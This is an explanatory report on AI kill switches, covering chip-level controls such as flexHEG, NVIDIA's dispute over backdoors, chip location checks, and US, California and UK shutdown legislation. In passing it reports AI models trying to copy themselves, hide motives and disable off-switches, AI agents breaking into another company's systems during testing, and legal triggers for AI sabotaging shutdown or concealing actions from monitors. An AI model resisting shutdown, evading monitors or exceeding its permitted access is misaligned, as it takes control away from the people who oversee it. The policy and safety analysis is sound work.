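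Few products come close to the security that flexHEG would need. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures. They could not estimate how much this would cost per device. That cost matters because an unauthorized training run would need thousands of chips, although breaking into one enclosure may be enough to steal a model.

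### Trusting the guarantee processor

A computer that can read an AI company's data and halt its chips is an obvious target. Petrie and Aarne warn that a government involved in designing or making the processors could hide a flaw in them and later use it to shut down a rival's accelerators or introduce small errors that slow the rival's research. Such errors would be harder to notice than a shutdown and could go undetected for months.

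They suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and having them vote, like the processors in the refinery's safety controllers, but acknowledge that each additional supplier might make sabotage easier. Several parties would have to sign any update to the rules, which raises the same problem as requiring several signatures on a license.

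These checks may not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch altered circuits once the chips are in use.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that does not require a processor both sides trust. It would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The inspector could later ask for the original data and check it against the fingerprints. The device would make it harder to send out the results of a secret project, but it would not stop the project from running.

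A rogue workload might also attack the guarantee processor through its firmware, which may contain bugs and has to interpret large amounts of data from the workload it is checking. Petrie's simpler security blocks give a workload much less to attack. The flexibility that lets a guarantee processor stop one job and let another continue also makes it harder to secure.

### Prototypes and timelines

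Published tests cover parts of flexHEG, but tests of a complete device are hard to find. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. A team listed by PL Network, a directory of technology projects, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum, but it gives no results. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h.

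BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes the most detailed public test, eight attempts to destroy GPUs with small explosive charges. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three were ineffective or unclear. The speaker called the method suitable for immediate deployment, which seems premature given these results and the permits and safety approvals it would need. The tests covered only the destruction of the chip, not the sensors that would trigger it, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

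In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They proposed a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. If the parts were easy to fit to existing hardware, deployment could follow in two to four years.

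The 2027 target now looks very optimistic. A tamper-evident enclosure could arrive sooner because it can use existing seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne thought one might be ready within one to three years. It would let inspectors see that someone had interfered with a chip, but it could not halt a job.

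## The dispute over kill switches in Nvidia's chips

In August 2025, Nvidia explained why it opposes kill switches, after China's internet regulator accused it of having already built one into its chips.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 specifically for China, to comply with US export limits (Caixin's *CX Briefing*, 2025). On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. The CAC acted under laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

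The CAC's evidence was secondhand. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, it cited American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's chips had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology. It also said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips.

The CAC may have been thinking of American research on chip governance. The 2024 IAPS think tank paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that chipmakers could probably add location checks cheaply, using only software. Petrie suggested in a 2024 firmware proposal that NVIDIA's H100 already had the security features needed for licensing. Both concern what NVIDIA could add to its chips, and neither shows that the H20 had a remote off-switch.

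NVIDIA denied the accusation at once. A spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

Outsiders examining Nvidia's chips would struggle to confirm that they contain no kill switch. A Chinese customer who believes the H20 has none today must also trust Nvidia, and the US government, not to add one in a later firmware update.

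### NVIDIA's case against a built-in switch

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that GPUs should never have such controls. Its main argument is that a hardwired switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit and that the owner could not remove. Good security uses several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system. NVIDIA points out that when researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to fix them. It thinks adding a weakness on purpose would reverse that policy.

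NVIDIA illustrates the stakes by listing machines that contain its GPUs, including medical scanners, air traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. This overstates the reach of the main proposals, since CNAS and Petrie wrote about chips for AI data centers. Mistakenly shutting down those chips could still hurt a hospital that relied on a model running on them.

NVIDIA's commercial argument against kill switches is that they would destroy trust in American technology. The summons supports this, because suspicion alone brought the company before a regulator. It is harder to estimate how many sales NVIDIA would lose if its chips had a real switch. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but export controls also restrict those sales.

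In its post, NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA attacks secret backdoors in much of the post, but Petrie and CNAS published their proposals, and buyers would know about the locks. The comparison is still useful because a driver who knew about the remote control would have good reason to object to it.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip, an NSA project, encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys it kept, an arrangement called key escrow. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws, that the central store of keys created a target for adversaries, and that government access made users distrust the system.

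The history of the Clipper chip only partly supports NVIDIA's worry that criminals would exploit a built-in control. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies so that neither could decrypt anything alone. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let criminals in. The equivalent for a chip lock would be an owner finding a way around it, which is a reason to doubt that the lock would work rather than a reason to think criminals could exploit it.

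A stolen key would also have different consequences. Someone with Clipper keys could have listened to private calls unnoticed. A thief with the signing key for a dead-man's switch like Petrie's could keep chips running but not stop them. NVIDIA's warning applies better to an off signal like Forzani's, because anyone who can produce the signal can stop the chip.

The Clipper chip is more persuasive as a warning about commercial risk. Splitting the keys did not make people want a product the government could unlock, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one.

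### How a location check differs from a switch

Supporters of hardware controls reply that NVIDIA's argument lumps together different kinds of controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that software for checking a chip's location would confirm only its approximate region, without revealing what model the chip was training or giving anyone a way to turn it off. The group adds that companies already collect more intrusive data on GPUs, such as power use and temperature.

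The check that the group defends relies on the speed of signals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have produced, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the round trip takes ten thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most this far away:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

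A fast enough reply to a server in Singapore could show that the chip is not in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply proves little, since the cause could be smuggling or a congested network.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET study of ways to locate chips. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of method: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They still regard inspections as a useful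 supplement, and Feldgoise acknowledged that timed signals have serious limitations.

One limitation is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press published the objection that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The same problem arises with a rogue workload, which could be running on a chip that is where it should be.

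Location checks could still help officials to find the hardware in an emergency, though a chip's silence would not confirm that it was off.

The supporters are right that a location check cannot stop a chip by itself, but it could become part of a system that does. If a chip needed a license to run, and the authorizer refused to license any chip outside an approved country, the check would help decide which chips stopped working. IAPS presented this kind of expansion as an advantage, writing that location features could "unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators", but a Chinese buyer could reasonably see it as a threat.

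### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The version of the act introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips.

Later versions of the bill are more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would allow on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, timed signals, and other mechanisms the Commerce Secretary might choose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office.

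That committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination, as far as is practicable with available technology. Rehman, a blogger without legal experience, objects that the "periodic" inspections it allows need not be random, so an owner who expected a visit could move smuggled chips beforehand. The objection seems sound. The bill might also allow methods that fail CSET's test, since Faisal reports that Commerce could require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

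None of the methods named in these versions would disable a chip, and the mechanism's stated purpose in the March text is to detect diversion. That text applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not provide a new way to stop an AI cluster in the United States. The March text is separate from the bill in Congress on shutting down AI systems.

The bill could lead to further controls later. An unofficial summary by PolicyRisk describes a one-year study of additional security mechanisms, covering feasibility, tamper resistance and the cost of getting around them. The summary also mentions a duty for export license holders to report chips that end up in the wrong place or are tampered with.

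The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is a small sum for the government, but it does not include what chipmakers would spend to meet the requirements.

There is disagreement over whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. However, NVIDIA's own software already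 does something similar to the tracking the bill would require.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that Congress might attach three chip measures to its annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to add the three bills, which include the Chip Security Act. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year.

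### From optional to required software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs. It can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide says this is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. Converge Digest reports that the software can read data from the GPUs but cannot change their settings, and that NVIDIA says the software contains no kill switch.

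The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is in-band. Customers install a small program on each GPU server, and someone with full control of the server could presumably remove it. Cryptographic checks on the GPUs should make reports harder to fake, but they cannot force a server to report.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep checking customers' sites in person.

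This is still far from a kill switch, and it does not contradict NVIDIA's claim that its chips contain none. But in 2025 NVIDIA defended monitoring software by saying that customers used it with their "knowledge and consent". That consent is weaker when a neocloud must accept the software. NVIDIA has shown that a chipmaker can impose a control through its terms of sale, without changing the chip.

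### Who holds the switch

In its post, NVIDIA distinguishes between software features that the user controls, such as the ability to erase a lost phone, and hardware that someone else controls. Some of its objections apply to both.

| Objection | Switch held by the owner | Switch held by the chipmaker or a government |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use it | Yes, against that owner's machines | Yes, possibly against many owners' machines |
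| Someone could trigger it by mistake | Yes | Yes, possibly across many companies |
| The owner cannot remove a flawed switch | Usually not a problem | Yes, if it is part of the chip |
| Someone could use it to put pressure on the owner | Only by breaking in | Yes |
| Foreign buyers may refuse the product | Unlikely | Yes |

Any remote off-switch carries a risk of attack, whoever holds it. If that risk were enough to rule out remote shutdown, it would also rule out the management controllers in NVIDIA's own servers. An assessment of an AI off-switch should weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, and NVIDIA's post discusses only the drawbacks.

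A kill switch held by an outsider increases the potential damage. One stolen login at a cloud company might stop a cluster, but a flaw in a lock shared by every NVIDIA chip might stop clusters around the world. Requiring several parties to approve an off signal would make a wrongful shutdown less likely but a necessary one slower. With a dead-man's switch like Petrie's, the same requirement would give more people the power to stop the chips, because any of them could withhold approval.

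The parking brake objection applies only when someone other than the chips' owner controls the switch. It is a strong objection because a government could use the switch in a trade dispute unrelated to safety. China would have good reason to reject a switch controlled by the United States, however carefully engineers had secured it, and the United States would surely reject one controlled by China. Dividing control between governments might help, but only if each trusted the others not to block chips for political reasons.

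An owner's switch avoids this objection, and NVIDIA has since built one in Sentry, its hardware for isolating misbehaving AI agents. This kind of switch is the right place to start for a company that wants to stop a rogue workload on its own servers. It is much less useful when the owner refuses to act or has lost control of its systems to the AI, or when a thief has the chips. Petrie and CNAS want someone other than the owner to hold the keys in those cases, and NVIDIA's post offers no other way to stop the chips in any of them.

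## The AI Kill Switch Act and related government proposals

A company may refuse to shut down its own AI systems, and US law does not clearly let the government force it to. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

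### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to companies that run a powerful AI system, offer it to others through an online service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A system counts as powerful if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at current US cloud prices. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

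If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the $100 million computing threshold equals 50 million GPU-hours, which the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs would use in 500 hours, or about three weeks. If the price later halved, the same computing would be worth $50 million, and a model could drop out of coverage while remaining just as capable. Homeland Security could correct this in its required annual update of the definitions.

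Other gaps come from the requirement that a company offer its system to others. The bill does not cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own work, and it probably does not cover a model still in training. It also seems not to cover a data center owner that only rents out space or machines. In the Brown white paper's scenario, the mid-sized company running the rogue agent would probably earn too little to be covered. The model's developer might be covered, but it controls neither the agent nor the hardware.

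Models that anyone can download raise a similar problem, because a developer cannot stop copies on other people's computers. On this problem, the bill only directs Homeland Security to consider how companies release their models when the department updates the definitions.

### Four required capabilities

Homeland Security would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency that already warns about exposed management controllers. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

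- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training. It also does not specify a shutdown method or require the off-switch to be independent of the system it stops. A company could therefore comply with ordinary software that cancels jobs over the in-band network, without using a management controller, a breaker or a lock inside a chip.

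The bill comes closest to addressing hardware in a list of milder responses that Homeland Security must consider including in the rule. Examples are reducing the computing power available to a system, slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that companies would have to disable or throttle technical processes rather than pull a physical switch, and that the law would still rely on their cooperation. It would also rely to some extent on the AI system's cooperation. Semafor points out that models have tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable off-switches. A company that can stop inference only if its model doesn't interfere with the scheduler might comply with the bill but fail to stop the model in the kind of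 emergency the bill is meant for.

The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown either. Homeland Security could investigate a company and demand documents before anything went wrong, but the bill would require the department to verify a shutdown only after ordering one.

### What would trigger an order

Before giving an order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

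- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

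These definitions are broad. The AI system itself must do the concealing, but the bill does not specify who must commit the sabotage, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might also trigger an order. The definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that pursues a trivial goal nobody gave it. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

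The secretary could order companies to act only after an incident had happened, although the rule could require them to be ready to act on a "credible risk". Concealment or sabotage would often come before any serious damage, so this limit matters less than it might seem. But someone would still have to notice the concealment or sabotage. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post on risk management, criticizes the California and federal proposals for assuming that people will recognize an imminent catastrophe.

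The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions) or other structured testing. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company did not trace the intrusion to its agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

Lieu cited this incident as a reason for the bill. The exclusion was probably not a response to it, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13 and OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Whether the bill would have covered the incident is debatable. The bill does not define a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the agents were in one throughout. The government could have replied that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment and attacked another company's real systems.

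The four days are a separate problem because an order has to go to a particular company, and Homeland Security would not have known which one until OpenAI traced the attack.

### Carrying out, checking and appealing an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its telemetry (the readings and records its systems produce automatically). It would also have to warn users and confirm to Homeland Security that it had carried out the order.

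Investigators would need the weights and telemetry to work out what happened. But the duty to preserve them could discourage a company from using the fastest off-switch, a forced power-off, because it would destroy any unsaved telemetry. A graceful shutdown might not work against a rogue AI. The bill requires preservation "as soon as practicable", which leaves some room to cut the power first. The company would also have to protect the saved weights from theft.

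The bill would require Homeland Security, rather than the company, to verify the shutdown through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. Homeland Security could choose the method, although an inspection would provide much stronger evidence than telemetry from a compromised system. The bill sets no deadline for the check.

A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and Homeland Security would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department had to respond. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, since a company could otherwise delay a shutdown by objecting. The lack of any expiry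 date or conditions for restarting the system is harder to justify.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $20 million a day, but that applies only to violations of the emergency provisions. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. Either penalty would be severe for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, since its revenue from the system would be about $1.4 million a day. A company with more than $7.3 billion a year in revenue from its system would take in more than $20 million a day, so paying the penalty might cost it less than shutting down. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

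Another clause could weaken the duty to keep a working off-switch. The bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report or a broken form, but it might also excuse a company whose off-switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired the switch within that time.

Supporters think companies have commercial reasons to comply anyway. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers that competitors cannot. There is some evidence for this, since TechTarget reports that some companies already write provisions resembling kill switches into their contracts with AI vendors.

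### Other proposals in Congress

On September 24, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require kill switches.

None of these bills has become law. There is no public sign that the House has acted on Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, since they introduced it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

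### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California lawmakers passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A later bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and is less strict. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill explains that developers had to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but did not have to maintain the ability to do so.

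Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026 revived parts of the vetoed bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order told state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms by November 16, according to Mills (2026) in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. It did not give anyone the power to shut down an AI system. Four outside experts advised the agencies, including Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. He said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that the question was whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

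The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to act. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The House bill would allow 15 days.

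The demonstration is the most important difference from the House bill, because an untested off-switch may have hidden dependencies like those that left Facebook's engineers without a backup network. But a demonstration that only stopped a cooperative model through the usual software would reveal little about stopping one that resisted.

These are still recommendations. State legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A state law would reach the many leading developers based in California, but the state would probably have less power over a data center operator in Texas or Indiana.

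### Britain's data center amendment

British members of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed regulations giving a minister last-resort authority to order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems in it, during an AI emergency. Before the House of Commons had considered the amendment, A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* reported that the government had not endorsed it.

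*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. Its headline quotes a warning that superintelligent systems created in the United States would "steamroll" a country even if it had a kill switch. This objection is serious because a British minister could close a British data center but could not stop a system running in Virginia. The power could still be useful, since a rogue workload might be running in Britain. Without the government's support, however, the amendment has little chance of passing.

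The proposals in the United States and Britain compare as follows:

| Proposal | Main requirement or power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large AI companies must be able to shut down their systems, and Homeland Security can order it | Introduced July 23, not enacted |
| Senate bill 5417 | AI kill switches | Not enacted |
| AI Emergency Button Act | AI developers must install a kill switch | Introduced September 24, not enacted |
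| Newsom's order and the resulting recommendations | Developers must demonstrate shutdown, and the state can order it | Recommendations published, legislation needed |
| UK amendment | A minister can order data centers or their AI systems to shut down | Government has rejected calls for a kill switch |

The EU's AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty official instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

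### Harm to other customers and users

Shutting down a data center to stop an AI application also stops every other service in the building. According to A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, a bank or exchange might lose trading and settlement systems, risk calculations, market data and the records it must keep by law. The shutdown also might not stop the AI application. Financial companies design their software to move to another region when one site fails, and an AI application built the same way could keep running elsewhere.

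Switching off only the dangerous workload would do much less damage. The operator would have to find the workload, then work out what else depended on the same machines and which passwords and tools the workload could still use. An agent might already have started transactions or queued jobs that would continue after the model stopped. A-Team Insight warns that, without this preparation, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling many unrelated services.

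An order aimed at a model spares the building's other customers, but it cuts off everyone who relies on the model. This happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to the public one, Claude Fable 5, on July 1, nearly three weeks later.

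Perez writes that the department used export controls because no law specifically governed stopping an AI system. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company was willing to let the government block unsafe models, but only under a fair and transparent legal process.

The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly if its developer cooperates, and that an order meant for some users can affect all of them if the company cannot apply it selectively. The House bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular users should reduce this kind of harm, but only if companies can identify the right users, which was the difficulty in June.

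TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same worry about the House bill on behalf of businesses that depend on AI. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Homeland Security to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and by requiring companies to tell users how an order might affect them. But companies would not have to tell users until they had received the order, which would give a hospital or a power company little time to switch to something else. Moving users to an earlier version of the model might let them keep working, if that version did not have the same fault.

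Politico reported that other governments were growing wary of Washington's influence over the American models they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The House bill gives foreign governments no role in a decision that could cut off their hospitals and businesses. That supports NVIDIA's argument that buyers may avoid products that another country can turn off.

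### Who decides and how to stop the system

Colgan and colleagues criticize policy proposals for neglecting how to carry out a shutdown, and the House bill is an example. It has several pages on orders, appeals and penalties, but a few lines on the shutdown capability.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" encourages the opposite mistake by making an institutional question sound like an engineering one. An off-switch also needs rules on who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts in that judgment. In February 2026, for example, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, although it was clearly marked and anyone was allowed to press it.

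Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently using rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

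So the study supports Perez's view for most kinds of harm, but for agents it supports Colgan and colleagues. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop harmful AI, because a system stopped early may never cause enough harm for anyone to report. The finding about agents is more useful here because a rogue workload is likely to be an agent. A law that gives officials authority without improving the technical means of shutdown would leave the main problem unsolved.

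Perez recommends a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over infrastructure. The House bill includes neither and authorizes orders only to the company offering the AI system. If that company could not carry out an order, the bill would not let Homeland Security send the order to the data center operator instead.

Congress still has good reasons not to write specific methods into a statute. Laws are slow to change, and if one required locks inside chips, companies would have to use something no manufacturer sells. Any single required method would also be wrong for many incidents. CISA could revise its rule every year, and it could discuss sensitive details with companies privately because the bill exempts the nonpublic information they submit from public records laws.

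This defense is unconvincing because the bill doesn't tell CISA to decide how companies must be able to stop their systems. The mandatory rule has to require the same four general capabilities, while the standards for shutting down a system are voluntary and due 180 days after the bill becomes law, three months later than the rule. CISA might try to require an off-switch that works without the host's software, but a company could argue that the bill never gave CISA that power.

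Congress could require companies to show that they can stop an AI system even after it has taken over the servers it runs on, without choosing the technology. The safety standard for refineries takes this approach, specifying how reliably a shutdown system must work but not which equipment to buy. An AI law could not set a dependable failure rate, because an AI system may resist shutdown, but it would at least rule out an off-switch that works only with the system's cooperation.
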